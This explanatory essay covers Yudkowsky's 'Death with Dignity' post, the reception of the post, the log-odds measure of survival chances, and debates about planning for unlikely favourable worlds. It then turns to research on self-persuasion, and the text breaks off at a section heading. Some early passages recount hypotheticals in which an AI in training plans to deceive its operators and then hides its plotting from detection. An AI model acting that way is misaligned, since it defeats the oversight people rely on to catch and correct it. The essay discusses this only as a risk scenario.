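# Yudkowsky's "Death with Dignity" and the dispute over planning for unlikely good worlds

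## What the post said and how seriously it was meant

Eliezer Yudkowsky is an American writer and researcher who has worked on the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence since the early 2000s. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. For most of its history, MIRI worked on the alignment problem, which is how to get an AI system to pursue the aims its makers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Yudkowsky worries about artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can match or outdo people at most intellectual work. He expects that an AGI with the wrong aims would kill everyone. In his June 2022 essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, he asked only for some alignment method that gives a significant chance of there being any survivors. He thought this was possible in principle, and wrote that people could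 probably do it if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, but he doubted they would have time to develop that knowledge themselves.

On 1 April 2022 Yudkowsky published a post titled "MIRI announces new 'Death With Dignity' strategy" on LessWrong, a discussion forum he had founded. He wrote in the opening summary that humanity was plainly not going to solve alignment, or even try very hard, and that since survival was out of reach, people should work on helping humanity "die with slightly more dignity". The date and the mock press-release title left many readers unsure whether he meant it.

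### The forecast and the advice

Yudkowsky began with his view of the field. MIRI had not solved alignment and at least knew that it had not. He gave the schemes of Paul Christiano, another prominent alignment researcher, no chance of working in real life. He then imagined where the work of Chris Olah, who tries to read what is going on inside neural networks, might lead. If it goes as well as current rates of progress allow, somebody at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, can give a highly speculative warning that a system twenty days into its training might be planning to deceive its operators. The managers ask what they are supposed to do about it. Nobody can tell them, because nobody knows how to build a system that will not do this, even if they can detect it. The managers carry on because the evidence is uncertain, rival projects are close behind, and stopping would not help anyway if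 the gloomy people are right. Before long the warning signal disappears.

He had told versions of this story before. A compilation of his earlier remarks, *Times that Eliezer has mentioned dying with dignity*, includes a passage from November 2021 in which an AI stops visibly plotting and its operators congratulate themselves on their latest fix. In the same conversation he ranked ways of failing by how undignified they were. He considered it undignified to train a system directly on the test cases that should have served as an independent check, worse to run the check, see bad behaviour and proceed anyway, and worse still never to have thought of a check.

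The April 2022 post has the same kind of ranking. Humanity dies in every case, but Yudkowsky thought it better to die after somebody had properly warned the managers and they had found reasonable-sounding grounds to go ahead. The next best case is a serious attempt to produce such a warning, which fails because the newest system stores its numbers in a slightly different format and nobody has time to adapt the method. The worst case is one where nobody tried. He judged MIRI's record in the same way, and thought it would have been much sadder to reach the end wondering whether one serious effort would have been enough.

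Yudkowsky measured dignity in humanity's log odds of survival, although the post up to that point could be read as being about how humanity would look on its tombstone. A project that doubles a minute chance of survival earns one bit of dignity. Under this definition, an action is dignified only if it makes survival more likely. He also stated what he called the real subtext, which was that if he was wrong about the problem in a way that made it easier, people's ability to use that luck would depend on how well they had prepared beforehand. But he immediately warned that being wrong usually makes things harder. Someone who is fundamentally wrong about rocketry does not usually get a rocket that flies perfectly on half the fuel; the rocket explodes even earlier than expected. He advised people to attach their feelings to the small gains, which they can actually get, rather than to the hope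 of surviving.

The rest of the post is an argument with an imaginary questioner. Yudkowsky denied that dignity means accepting death and giving up, because giving up would not raise the log odds. He admitted to trying a little less hard than before. He had fought hardest when he put the chance of survival nearer 50%, had partly burned himself out, and thought he could now be kind to himself. He rejected at length the idea that a person with a clever scheme should act as if it will work because everyone dies otherwise. He saw this as leaving reality for a world that is easier to save. He also rejected public panic, since it teaches onlookers to associate the belief with people who cannot control themselves.

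In the longest exchange, the questioner repeatedly proposed deceiving the public about how much hope there is, to keep people calm and gather resources. Yudkowsky replied that if good people lie, their words stop carrying information, and they lose the ability to coordinate when an unexpected chance appears. He compared the proposal to robbing a bank for the poor. Some people, he thought, see at once that the robbery would have bad effects on banks, trust and reputation. Others count only the poor family's gain as a "consequence", and he told them to stop reasoning in terms of expected utility altogether. He assured the reader, "My ethics aren't for sale at the price point of failure." He had particular readers in mind, conceding that some of his self-described fans might not be safe company in a desperate situation. He still spoke plainly, because he thought years of trying not to panic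 people had achieved nothing.

### Odds and the logistic success curve

The arithmetic behind the unit goes back to *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, a dialogue Yudkowsky wrote for MIRI in 2017. One character, Amber, has invested in a company building drones to buy and sell goods in countries with poor markets. The other, a computer-security expert named Coral, concludes that the head of the project, Mr. Topaz, lacks even ordinary caution about how his system might go wrong, and that nobody can add security afterwards. Amber pleads with her to help anyway, saying that even raising the chance of a secure product from 0% to 10% would be worth a great deal to the people who need the drones. Coral replies that hard work on a project like this multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points.

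Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. A 50% chance means odds of 1 to 1, and an 80% chance means odds of 4 to 1. Coral puts the odds against Topaz's success at 1,000,000 to 1. With great tact and a few well-placed tips, she might make success five times as likely and bring the odds against it down to 200,000 to 1. His chance of success would rise from about 0.0001% to about 0.0005%, both of which Coral rounds to 0.0%.

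Taking the logarithm of the odds turns multiplication into addition, so every doubling of the odds counts as one equal step, called a bit. If x is the number of bits above or below even odds, the probability of success is 1 / (1 + 2^(−x)). Plotted against x, this gives an S-shaped curve, which lies almost flat near 0%, climbs most steeply at 50% and flattens again near 100%. Yudkowsky calls it the logistic success curve. A fivefold improvement in the odds is worth about 2.3 bits wherever a project stands on the curve, but its effect on the probability varies enormously:

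| Chance before | Odds before | Odds after a fivefold gain | Chance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001% | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1 to 200,000 | 0.0005% |
| 15% | 3 to 17 | 15 to 17 | 47% |
| 50% | 1 to 1 | 5 to 1 | 83% |
| 99% | 99 to 1 | 495 to 1 | 99.8% |

The 15% case also comes from Coral. Such a project is on the part of the curve where it makes sense to look for ways to reach 30% or 80%. Topaz would need about twenty doublings to reach even odds, and after thirteen he would still be below 1%. Someone who watched only the percentages would see almost no change for most of the way.

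In 2022 Yudkowsky placed humanity at the same point on the curve where he had earlier placed Mr. Topaz, but he drew different advice from it. Coral recommends triage, in which people at some point give up on what they cannot salvage and look for a better project. Humanity has no second planet to move its effort to, so in the post he uses the curve to argue for continuing to gain bits of log odds, even when the gains are too small to notice as percentages. The dialogue also contains an early form of the dispute over clever schemes, when Amber offers to assume that Coral is wrong because Amber cannot win otherwise.

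### "More dignity on the mainline"

Yudkowsky attached the word "dignity" to the idea in early September 2021, in a long online chat with a group of anonymous invitees. MIRI (2021) published the transcript on 11 November that year as *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions*. A participant asked what he would have researchers work on if he were dictator. He first answered that he did not know. He saw no way out through hard work alone, but he said people could hope for a miracle that broke some part of his model of the situation. Preparing for an unknown miracle, he said, probably looked like "Trying to die with more dignity on the mainline", where the mainline is the outcome most likely under one's own model. By "miracle" he meant a helpful surprise, not something supernatural or of negligible probability.

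The phrase therefore already stood for a kind of readiness seven months before the post, and in the chat he gave examples of what readiness would take. He wanted to be able to run sizeable machine-learning projects with a few trusted people and publish nothing. Any world that received a miracle would plausibly need that ability, so he wanted to start building it immediately, though he was not sure how. He also wished that DeepMind would let researchers keep discoveries secret without losing pay or promotion, because each published advance shortens the time until somebody builds AGI.

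The transcript also gives the reasons for Yudkowsky's pessimism more fully than the post does. He blamed technical difficulty more than politics. He could imagine the leading laboratory holding back, and perhaps the next one too. But he expected the technology to reach less careful companies, hobbyists and intelligence services with stolen copies within about two years, and he did not believe that anyone could align a system powerful enough to stop them in that time. He thought a delay without technical progress would only postpone the disaster.

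### Which parts were a joke

The post ends with the questioner asking whether it is all an April Fool's joke. "Why, of course!" Yudkowsky answers, then corrects himself and calls it a preview of what he might need to say later, if matters really get that desperate. When the relieved questioner asks how to decide which mental world to live in, he replies that the way to decide is to work out what is true. Just before this exchange, he had written that people who might panic should have an easy line of retreat, which strongly suggests that he called the post a joke to give them one.

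Some readers wanted a clearer statement of how serious the post was. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, gave one in a comment that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, endorsed. As far as Bensinger knew, the only jokes were the title and the final answer, in which Yudkowsky pretended the rest was a joke. Everything else was Yudkowsky's honest view in his usual colloquial style, in which "0%" does not mean literally zero. He also said the post was not a policy. MIRI had not given up on reducing the risk, was open to becoming more hopeful if things improved, and did not tell its researchers what probabilities to hold or how to motivate themselves. Bensinger did confirm that people who thought success very unlikely held most of the weight in MIRI's research leadership, or at least more than those with any other view. He added that this was not very new, since Soares had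 reportedly put the chance of adequate safeguards at 5% in 2014.

To show that not all the staff shared the leaders' pessimism, Bensinger cited five answers from MIRI researchers to a survey he had run a year earlier: 66%, 70%, 70%, 96% and 98%. According to his *"Existential risk from AI" survey results* (2021), the question was how likely it is that the future's overall value will be "drastically less than it could have been" because AI systems do not do what the people deploying them intended. That includes futures in which people survive but lose most of what they might have had, so the answers are not estimates of the chance of extinction alone. Only five of the 17 people he asked at MIRI reported that affiliation in their replies, and he warned that they might not be typical. The figures do support his narrow point that not everyone at MIRI put the chance of success below 5%. All five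 were still far above the median answer of 30% across the survey's 44 respondents, who came from several organisations.

The comment settled what Yudkowsky believed, but not whether he should have ended the post as he did. One commenter argued that if he really thought things were this desperate, his last answer was a lie of exactly the sort he had just condemned. Another compared it to falsely praising a friend's cooking, which the friend would prefer to the truth. That seems close to how Yudkowsky meant the answer to work, but it is hard to reconcile with his refusal, a few paragraphs earlier, to keep people's spirits up by pretending.

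### First reactions

Several early readers complained that the post blurred the line between joking and being serious. One commenter had heard from three people who had each lost most of a day or more trying to get the post out of their heads, and thought it unkind to be so unclear when many readers treat Yudkowsky as an authority. Another said the post had brought them to tears. Someone else wrote later that it had harmed their mental health for months and that they still recoiled from the word "dignity". Other readers felt calmer because Yudkowsky had spoken frankly.

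Reports conflict on whether the post drew people into alignment work or put them off. A computer science student at MIT wrote that it had persuaded two of a group of three friends, the writer included, not to work on alignment. Another commenter, who had occasionally talked with newcomers to the field, would not have been surprised if most of the people who joined in the following year had done so mainly because of the post. Many of those newcomers said they had not realised how dire things looked, or had assumed that MIRI was handling the problem. These are anecdotes, and nobody seems to have counted. People who work in the field are also far more likely to meet those who joined than those who chose something else.

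In the top comment, the user AI_WAIFU flatly refused to make dignity the aim. Whatever the odds and whatever the best course of action, AI_WAIFU wrote, doing so is emotionally "tantamount to giving up", and a person with that aim will not fight as hard as one who wants to win. This claim is about motivation, and it could be right even if Yudkowsky's forecast is right. A colleague of Yudkowsky's liked both attitudes. He thought AI_WAIFU's guards against losing the will to work and Yudkowsky's against losing sight of reality, but he would not have recommended the "dignity" framing to everyone. The user Vaniver defended the framing with the case of a man who has devoted his life to building a time machine and cannot bear to stop because the stakes are so high. Vaniver argued that the man would do better to accept the evidence and aim at something he can build. Vaniver granted that honesty about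 the situation may put off some volunteers, but said that lying to keep up morale makes no sense in an intellectual war.

Another commenter proposed replacing "dignity" with "heroism" throughout the post. The forecast and the recommended work would stay the same, but readers might be more willing to do the work. The commenter thought even "raw log-odds-of-survival" would motivate people better than "dignity".

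## Log odds of survival as the thing to maximise

Leaving aside the word "dignity", Yudkowsky proposed that people judge their work by how far it raises humanity's log odds of survival. If p is the chance of survival, the log odds in bits are

log2(p / (1 − p))

This comes to 0 when p is 50% and about −10 when p is 0.1%. One more bit doubles p / (1 − p), which turns a chance of p into 2p / (1 + p). The gain in probability is therefore p(1 − p) / (1 + p), and its size depends very much on the starting point:

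| Chance before | Log odds before | Chance after one more bit | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | −10.0 | 0.2% | 0.1 |
| 1% | −6.6 | 2.0% | 1.0 |
| 10% | −3.2 | 18.2% | 8.2 |
| 50% | 0 | 66.7% | 16.7 |
| 90% | +3.2 | 94.7% | 4.7 |
| 99% | +6.6 | 99.5% | 0.5 |

The slope of the logistic success curve explains the pattern. The derivative of the log odds, measured in bits, with respect to p is 1 / (ln 2 × p(1 − p)), so probability rises at a rate of ln 2 × p(1 − p) per bit. The product p(1 − p) is 0.25 at 50% and about 0.001 at 0.1%, which makes the curve about 250 times steeper at 50%. When p is small, 1 − p is almost 1, so an extra bit roughly doubles the probability.

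How much a bit adds to the probability of survival therefore depends on the starting probability. Someone who cares only about whether humanity survives should give up about 167 times as much for a bit at 50% as for a bit at 0.1%. *Defence from extinction and log-odds* (2021), a blog post from five months before Yudkowsky's, asks whether there is a scale on which every step down in extinction risk deserves the same resources. It tries out log odds, but its author admits giving no good case for minimising them. The post does find them convenient in one way. If extinction requires several defences to fail, and is unlikely overall, its log odds are roughly the sum of the logarithms of the separate failure probabilities. Likewise, if survival is unlikely and requires several things to go right, doubling the chance of any one of them adds about one bit.

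### Why count in bits

Counting in bits is most useful to people who think the odds are terrible, because "0%" can stand for a huge range of probabilities. A chance of 1 in 100 is 6.6 bits below even odds, 1 in 100,000 is 16.6 bits below, and 1 in a billion is 29.9 bits below. Readers of the post could not tell which of these Yudkowsky had in mind. Bensinger said he would not have believed one in a billion even if Yudkowsky had told him. One in 100,000 was also much lower than his own estimate, but it did not make him suspect a misunderstanding. A project that raised humanity's chance of survival from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 100 would have gained about ten bits, and survival would still be very unlikely.

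Christiano also liked valuing actions by log odds, though he disagreed with most of the post's empirical claims and disliked most of its words. He thought people with very different views of the problem could more easily agree that something reduces the risk by one bit than that it halves the risk.

Christiano gave an example in which he puts the risk of doom at 20% and Yudkowsky puts it at 99%. Researchers then have a huge success with ontology identification, which means making sense of the alien knowledge inside an AI model. Christiano's estimate might fall to 10%, cutting the risk in half, while Yudkowsky's might fall to 98%, cutting it by about 1%. Measured in bits, though, the two changes are nearly equal. Christiano's estimate of the odds of survival rises from 4:1 to 9:1, a factor of 2.25, or 1.17 bits. Yudkowsky's rises from 1:99 to 2:98, a factor of about 2.02, or 1.01 bits. Christiano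 thought they really disagreed about how doomed humanity is anyway, rather than about how much a piece of work helps.

Another commenter imagined two people opening a combination lock in the dark, unable to see how many dials it has. They learn that the first digit is 3. Both can agree that this is worth 3.3 bits, the base-2 logarithm of 10, even if one thinks there are three dials, with 6.6 bits to go, and the other thinks there are ten, with nearly 30 to go. Similarly, the commenter suggested, optimists and pessimists might agree that training AI systems on human feedback is a useful part of the solution, since nobody has to write out the system's goals by hand. The comparison with log odds works only while opening the lock is unlikely. When one dial remains, learning its digit raises the chance of a correct guess from 10% to certainty, which is still 3.3 bits of information but an infinite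 gain in log odds.

Another comment used an analogy instead of logarithms. A plane has crashed in the ocean, and the survivors know that the shore is to the west but not how far. An optimist thinks it is just over the horizon and a pessimist thinks it is a thousand miles away, but they can agree on how far they have swum and that they should keep swimming west. The analogy makes agreement look easier than it is, because alignment researchers often disagree about which approaches would help. Yudkowsky gave Christiano's schemes no chance of working, so they presumably disagree about how many bits those schemes are worth and how far there is to go.

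In the 2017 dialogue on MIRI's website, Coral only asserts that success probabilities often follow a logistic curve. Thomas Kwa, commenting on the 2022 post, described a case in which they would. Suppose alignment succeeds if research quality exceeds some threshold T, and this quality follows a logistic distribution, a bell-shaped curve with mean m and spread s. The chance of success is then 1 / (1 + e^(−(m − T)/s)), and the natural log odds are (m − T)/s. Work that raises the mean by one unit adds 1/s to the log odds whatever T is, so people who disagree about T can still agree about the gain.

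They do have to agree about s, and the shape of the curve matters too. If quality followed a normal distribution, raising the mean by half a standard deviation would add 1.2 bits for someone whose initial estimate is 50%, but 2.2 bits for someone whose initial estimate is 0.13%. Nobody knows the right distribution. The user Raemon doubted that the arithmetic was much use in practice, having never seen an argument about the chance of success rigorous enough to do real maths on.

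### An objection from expected utility

One commenter argued that, joking aside, the measure is incoherent as an objective. The objection relies on John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theorem that anyone whose choices under risk meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising the expected value of some utility function. If the only outcomes are survival, with utility S, and extinction, with utility E, a plan with probability p of survival has expected utility pS + (1 − p)E = E + p(S − E). This is linear in p, so anyone who prefers survival should choose the plan with the highest overall probability of survival. Log odds are not linear in p.

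The commenter compared a sure 0.5% chance of survival with an even gamble between 0.1% and 1%. The gamble gives an overall chance of 0.55%, so it is better. But its average log odds are −8.3 bits, compared with −7.6 for the sure 0.5%. Somebody who maximised expected log odds would therefore reject the gamble, because falling from 0.5% to 0.1% loses 2.3 bits and rising from 0.5% to 1% gains only 1.0.

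The answer also depends on whether one averages over the coin flip before or after taking the log odds. A person who treats the whole gamble as a single 0.55% chance scores it at −7.5 bits and accepts it, while one who works out the log odds for each side of the coin and then averages them refuses it. The commenter also wondered whether uncertainty about logical facts should count the same as uncertainty about quantum events. Anyone who maximises plain probability can ignore that question and combine both kinds of uncertainty into one probability.

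Someone who maximises expected log odds might even avoid information. Suppose they put the chance of survival at 0.55% and could find out for free whether it is 0.1% or 1%. The expected probability after finding out is still 0.55%, but the expected log odds are 0.8 bits lower, so they would pay not to find out. Yudkowsky tells people in the same post to work out what is true, so this would be an odd rule for him to recommend. Above 50% the log-odds curve bends the other way, and the same person would make the opposite mistake, preferring an even gamble between 99% and 99.9%, which averages 99.45%, to a sure 99.5%.

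Vaniver pointed out that a unit of measurement need not be a utility function. People measure their wealth in dollars without valuing every dollar equally. If log odds are only a unit, most of the problem goes away. Log odds rise whenever probability rises, so the two measures rank options in the same order if people know the chance of survival under each option. They can disagree when somebody averages over uncertain results or compares gains from different starting points.

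### Log odds as a short-run guide

Yudkowsky defended log odds as a guide to short-term play when probabilities are low, comparing it to betting fractions of a bankroll. A gambler with many bets ahead should refuse one that has a 51% chance of doubling all his money and a 49% chance of bankrupting him, even though he would make money on average. Yudkowsky gave three conditions for playing this way: more opportunities to gain log odds should lie ahead, there should be no later opportunities to gain a large amount of probability at once, and the game should eventually reach a point of diminishing returns. He wrote that people chase "dignity" in the short term, but that in the long term "you play for absolute probabilities."

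This concedes the objector's point about the final goal, and the remaining question is whether log odds are a good way to get there. Suppose humanity starts at odds of 1 to 1,000,000 and chooses between two projects in every round. A safe project doubles the odds of survival. A risky project either multiplies them by five or divides them by five, with equal probability. The risky project gains zero bits on average, but it multiplies the odds by 2.6 on average. The final chance of survival depends on how many rounds there are:

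| Rounds | Safe project every time | Risky project every time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0002% | 0.00026% |
| 10 | 0.10% | 0.44% |
| 30 | 99.9% | 6% |

With one round or ten, the risky project is better, because a rare run of luck adds more to the overall chance of survival than steady doubling does. With thirty rounds the safe project is far better, because probability cannot go above 100% and most of the gain from an exceptional run of luck is wasted. This is the diminishing returns in Yudkowsky's third condition. But he thinks humanity is far down the curve and running out of time, which sounds more like the cases with one or ten rounds. If so, someone maximising absolute probability should sometimes take a gamble that loses bits on average. Yudkowsky has other reasons, unrelated to logarithms, to distrust desperate gambles.

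Another difficulty, raised in a reply to Yudkowsky, is that a person's present estimate should already equal the average of the estimates they expect to hold later. Someone who really foresaw thirty doublings should therefore start at 99.9%, not one in a million. The low starting figure makes sense only as an estimate of the chance of survival if people do no further work.

Another reply defended log odds more modestly, comparing them to the count of violated constraints that a computer program called WalkSAT uses to search for solutions. WalkSAT looks for an arrangement of variables that satisfies a long list of constraints, and changes variables to reduce the number violated. An arrangement that violates one constraint is no more a solution than one that violates fifty, but the count helps the program choose what to change next. Designers of game-playing AI sometimes reward it for clearing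 levels for the same reason, though they want it to finish the whole game. Bits of log odds can similarly help people choose what to work on next, so long as nobody averages them over gambles.

Yudkowsky admitted that he fought hardest when the odds of survival looked nearly even. This fits maximising the probability of survival better than maximising log odds, because each added bit of log odds raises the probability most when the odds are near even. If he had valued every bit equally, worsening odds would have given him no reason to ease off. His partial burnout might explain some of the change, but he also gave the lower odds as a reason.

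### Comparison with Bostrom's rule

Some readers wondered why Yudkowsky used logarithms. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already proposed "maxipok", the rule that people should maximise the probability of an acceptable outcome, meaning one without an existential catastrophe. Bostrom's rule uses plain probability, so the gamble between 0.1% and 1% would be acceptable under it. It also requires slightly more than survival, since humanity could survive and still permanently lose most of its potential. Bensinger's reading of dignity is very close to maxipok. He described maximising dignity as maximising the probability that humanity survives and builds a flourishing civilisation, reframed to guard against wishful thinking.

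One commenter took Yudkowsky to be recommending Bostrom's maxipok rule together with three beliefs about the present situation. The first is that the chance of success is very low by default. The second is that many plans that seem to offer a small but attractive chance, such as starting a third world war to get a 2% chance of aligning AI, are basically fake, and people choose them because they feel there has to be a plan. The third is that no available plan would succeed alone, but many smaller steps could help an unexpected plan to work. The commenter's example was electing a president who takes careful reasoning seriously, so that a warning like Einstein's letter to Roosevelt about the atomic bomb would be more likely to have an effect. Somebody with these beliefs could follow maxipok and make much the same choices as Yudkowsky recommends, without using log odds.

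## The case for betting on an unlikely assumption, and Yudkowsky's case against it

A bit of progress adds most to humanity's chance of survival when the odds are near even. It can therefore make sense to prepare for a world in which survival is a real possibility, even for someone who thinks the actual world is probably worse. The imaginary questioner in Yudkowsky's post gives a crude version of this leverage argument, in which all of humanity's expected utility lies in worlds where the questioner's own scheme works. Other people have made the argument much more carefully.

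### Aiming at the world where effort counts

Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that alignment is so hard that humanity has only a 0.1% chance of survival, and a 10% chance that it is moderately hard, which would put survival at 50%. The overall chance of survival is about 5.1%, and 98% of that comes from the moderate world. The researcher can choose between two projects that cost the same. Each adds one bit to the log odds of survival, but only in the world it suits:

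| | Hard world | Moderate world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that this is the real world | 90% | 10% |
| Survival before the project | 0.1% | 50% |
| Survival after one more bit | 0.2% | 66.7% |
| Gain in overall survival, in percentage points | 0.09 | 1.7 |

The project for the moderate world does almost 19 times as much good, and the researcher can choose it without believing anything false. They can still think the moderate world is unlikely, say so when asked, and bet money that they are in the hard one.

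People have mostly used this argument to decide which AI timelines to plan for, meaning how soon to assume transformative AI will arrive. In *What considerations influence whether I have more influence*, the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo (2020) asked whether he should favour plans for short timelines by more than their probability alone would justify. Another forum user pointed out that he could not control whether there would be warning shots, which are alarming but survivable AI failures. Kokotajlo replied that he could not control whether a black hole was heading for Earth either, but he was justified in acting as if there was none, because otherwise everyone was doomed anyway. He suspected that warning shots were a milder case. If humanity had a 1% chance of success without them and a 10% chance with them, he would probably do more good by preparing for worlds that had them. One extra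 bit, which doubles the odds of success, would add 1.0 percentage point to the chance of success without warning shots and 8.2 points with them. If a bit took the same effort in both cases, preparing for worlds with warning shots would do more good unless the chance of warning shots was below about 11%.

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), by the research organisation Forethought, defines leverage as a strategy's expected impact if a given scenario comes true, separately from how probable that scenario is. Forethought estimates that a future without AI takeover would be worth 30–50% more if full automation of AI research came around 2035 rather than 2027. Cutting the risk of takeover by 1 percentage point in the 2035 scenario would therefore do as much good as cutting it by up to 1.5 points in the 2027 scenario. Forethought finds it plausible that experienced researchers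 who can start immediately would manage the larger cut in the 2027 scenario. It thinks funders have more leverage in the later scenario, because new projects need time before they can use large sums well.

Another essay, *Timelines to what*, estimates that 15% of the important decisions about AI will come before 2029. Its author guesses that work in that period counts three times as much as work in 2029–2036, and that work after 2036 counts only a third as much. With those weights, the period before 2029 deserves 44% of a person's attention. The author admits that the multipliers may be totally wrong, but with this method nobody has to raise the 15% estimate to justify the 44%.

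The reasons listed in Delaney's *What timelines to act on* suggest that the argument can also lead optimists and pessimists to opposite priorities. Someone who thinks doom is unlikely may expect most of the risk to come from unusually short timelines, and should work on those. Someone who thinks doom is very likely may expect most of the surviving worlds to have long timelines, and might do more good by focusing on them.

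### A miracle that nobody specified

Yudkowsky's main objection was that the questioner was wrong about which worlds survive. He thought they were the ones where people stayed realistic and so were ready for a miracle they had not foreseen. Any particular miracle picked in advance is much less likely.

This is partly a leverage argument too. If the mainline is as bad as Yudkowsky believes, preparation hardly ever helps unless the mainline is wrong, so most of its value also lies in improbable worlds. He and the questioner disagree about whether to name the surprise beforehand. Suppose the 10% chance of a moderate world consists of ten different surprises, each with a 1% chance and each bringing survival to 50%. A project tailored to one of them might add a full bit if that surprise occurs, raising overall survival by 0.17 points. General preparation might add only a quarter of a bit but help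 with all ten, raising overall survival by 0.43 points. If a single surprise accounted for half of the 10%, the project tailored to it would add more than general preparation, at 0.83 points.

The objection is therefore a real argument, and its strength depends on how thinly the chance of survival is spread across the possible surprises. But Yudkowsky's description of the worlds that survive AGI is a forecast, and nobody has a sample of such worlds to check it against.

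### Stacked assumptions

Yudkowsky next replied that people make this kind of bet repeatedly. When they meet an unpleasant fact, they say that they are doomed if it is true and may as well assume it is not, and then they do the same with the next one. Each assumption makes the world they are planning for less likely. Even if expected utility could justify staking everything on an unlikely premise, he wrote, a person could do it only once.

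Suppose a plan needs several assumptions, each with a 30% chance of holding given that the earlier ones hold. If they all hold, the world is the moderate one from the earlier example, and otherwise it is the hard one. The gains from one bit, in percentage points of overall survival, are:

| Assumptions | Chance that all hold | Gain from the moderate-world project | Gain from the hard-world project |
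|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 5.0 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 9% | 1.5 | 0.09 |
| 3 | 2.7% | 0.45 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.81% | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.24% | 0.04 | 0.10 |

The hard-world project becomes the better choice once the moderate world's chance falls below about 0.6%. After four assumptions the plan is still barely better, but after five the hard-world project is more than twice as good.

The arithmetic supports limiting the number of unlikely assumptions, but not to one. The chance that all the assumptions hold together is what matters, and someone who multiplied honestly could stop at four. Yudkowsky's stricter rule makes more sense as a safeguard for people who do not multiply. He said they usually fail to notice when they are making such an assumption, let alone count how often they do it, but he gave no data for this. His observation also leaves open whether an assumption is a step the plan needs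 or just a comfortable improbability, a distinction Jeffrey Ladish drew in his reply to the post.

### Schemes that look promising and schemes that do harm

Yudkowsky also distrusted the probabilities that people give their schemes. He expected alignment to be like rocketry or computer security, but worse, because nobody has done it before, tests cannot fully cover the real conditions, and the target is small. If a scheme seemed certain to work even to him, he might give it a 50% chance in practice, and he gave 0% to one that seemed to have a 40% chance.

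These figures fit a single discount. If "certain" means 99%, or odds of 99 to 1, then reducing it to 50% divides the odds by 99. The same division turns 40% into 0.7%, which Yudkowsky would call zero. It would also turn the 10% chance of the moderate world into 0.1%, well below the point where the ranking flips. Anyone who uses the leverage argument therefore has to explain where the 10% came from. If it reflects a researcher's hopes for a favourite scheme, it needs the discount. But if it is a considered judgement of how hard alignment might be, and already allows for optimism, the discount would correct for optimism twice. The size of the discount is also a guess, based on other fields.

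In *Pascal Cuts Both Ways*, a speech about very low odds, Speyer warns against the opposite mistake of confusing the odds a model implies with one's overall odds. A person's best model of AI may imply almost certain doom, but if they think the model could well be wrong, their overall estimate of the chance of survival should be higher than the model's.

Yudkowsky's last reply was that desperate schemes usually do harm, because the people who invent them dismiss objections by saying that everyone is doomed otherwise. The schemes also take resources from sounder work. In the two-world example, the hard world contributes only 0.09 points to overall survival, so a scheme that wiped out this contribution would lose less than the moderate-world project gains. Harm in the moderate world is much more serious. A blunder that halves the odds there reduces survival from 50% to 33%, which lowers overall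 survival by 1.7 points, exactly as much as an extra bit would have raised it. Reckless schemes are therefore most dangerous in the worlds where good work counts most. The arithmetic supports that conclusion, but the claim that desperate schemes usually do harm is another generalisation about people, and Yudkowsky listed no cases.

### How an assumption can turn into a belief

Yudkowsky wrote that people who condition their probabilities on something false on the mainline have "mentally stepped out of reality". As a point of logic, this goes too far, since someone who packs an umbrella on a day that will probably be dry has planned for an unlikely world without losing touch with the real one. But a person who works under an assumption for years might gradually stop treating it as one, and psychologists have found effects of this kind.

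Derek Koehler's *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991) reviewed studies in which people became more confident that a possibility was true after explaining or imagining it. Koehler argued that any task in which people temporarily treat a hypothesis as true is enough to produce this effect, because it changes how they represent the problem, weigh the evidence and search for information, and they give less consideration to other possibilities. Koriat, Fiedler and Bjork (2006) describe a 1978 experiment in which people who had imagined Gerald Ford winning the 1976 US presidential election thought a Ford victory more likely than did people who had imagined Jimmy Carter winning.

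In *Self-Persuasion*, Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele (2021) looked for a similar effect outside the laboratory, at four international debating competitions. The organisers randomly assigned 473 debaters to argue for or against motions on topics such as free movement in the EU, and gave them 15 minutes to prepare. Just before the debate, the debaters estimated the chance that certain factual statements were true, and could win money for accuracy. One statement was that more than 35% of British respondents to a 2018 survey thought the Schengen Area had more disadvantages than advantages for their country. Debaters rated a statement as more likely to be true if it helped their side. They also became more confident that their side would win the same debate in other rooms. Both shifts were about a quarter of a standard deviation. Raising the prize for accuracy from €5 to €50 did not measurably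 reduce the bias about facts, and neither did an hour of hearing the other side.

The debaters knew that chance had picked their side, so people can come to believe an assumption even when they know it is only an assumption. The shift was modest, about a fifth of the average in laboratory studies, and debaters are trying to persuade others, which a planner need not do. But part of the bias arose because debaters put more work into arguments for their own side, and someone who spends a career on the details of one favourable world could easily develop the same imbalance.

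Fear may increase wishful thinking. *Anticipatory Anxiety and Wishful Thinking* (Engelmann, Lebreton and colleagues, 2024) reports five experiments in which 1,714 participants identified patterns on a screen, some of which might bring an electric shock or a loss of money. People were worse at recognising the threatening patterns, especially when the images were ambiguous. The effect disappeared when they could gain money instead of losing it. Evidence about AI risk is also frightening and ambiguous, although recognising a pattern is very different from forecasting the future of AI.

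A small exercise by Raemon comes closest to the behaviour Yudkowsky complained about. *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and "Cope"* (2024) describes how three junior alignment researchers each had to plan a complete solution to a level of the puzzle game *Baba Is You* before trying anything. Each decided the level was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, gave that assumption about a 70% chance, and found it was false. Each then did the same twice more with new assumptions, so all nine predictions failed. If the stated chances had been accurate and the errors independent, the probability of nine failures would have been less than 1 in 30,000.

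The researchers had a better excuse than people working on AI do, because the puzzle was designed to be solvable and alignment comes with no such guarantee. They could reasonably infer that something made the level possible, but they mistakenly gave most of that confidence to the first explanation they thought of. A later group that included more experienced people and several pessimists did better. One solved the level at the first attempt, and another failed but had given a suitably low estimate. The exercise had only a handful of players and no control group, and such puzzles are deliberately counterintuitive, so it illustrates Yudkowsky's observation but doesn't show how common the mistake is.

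### Accepting a claim without believing it

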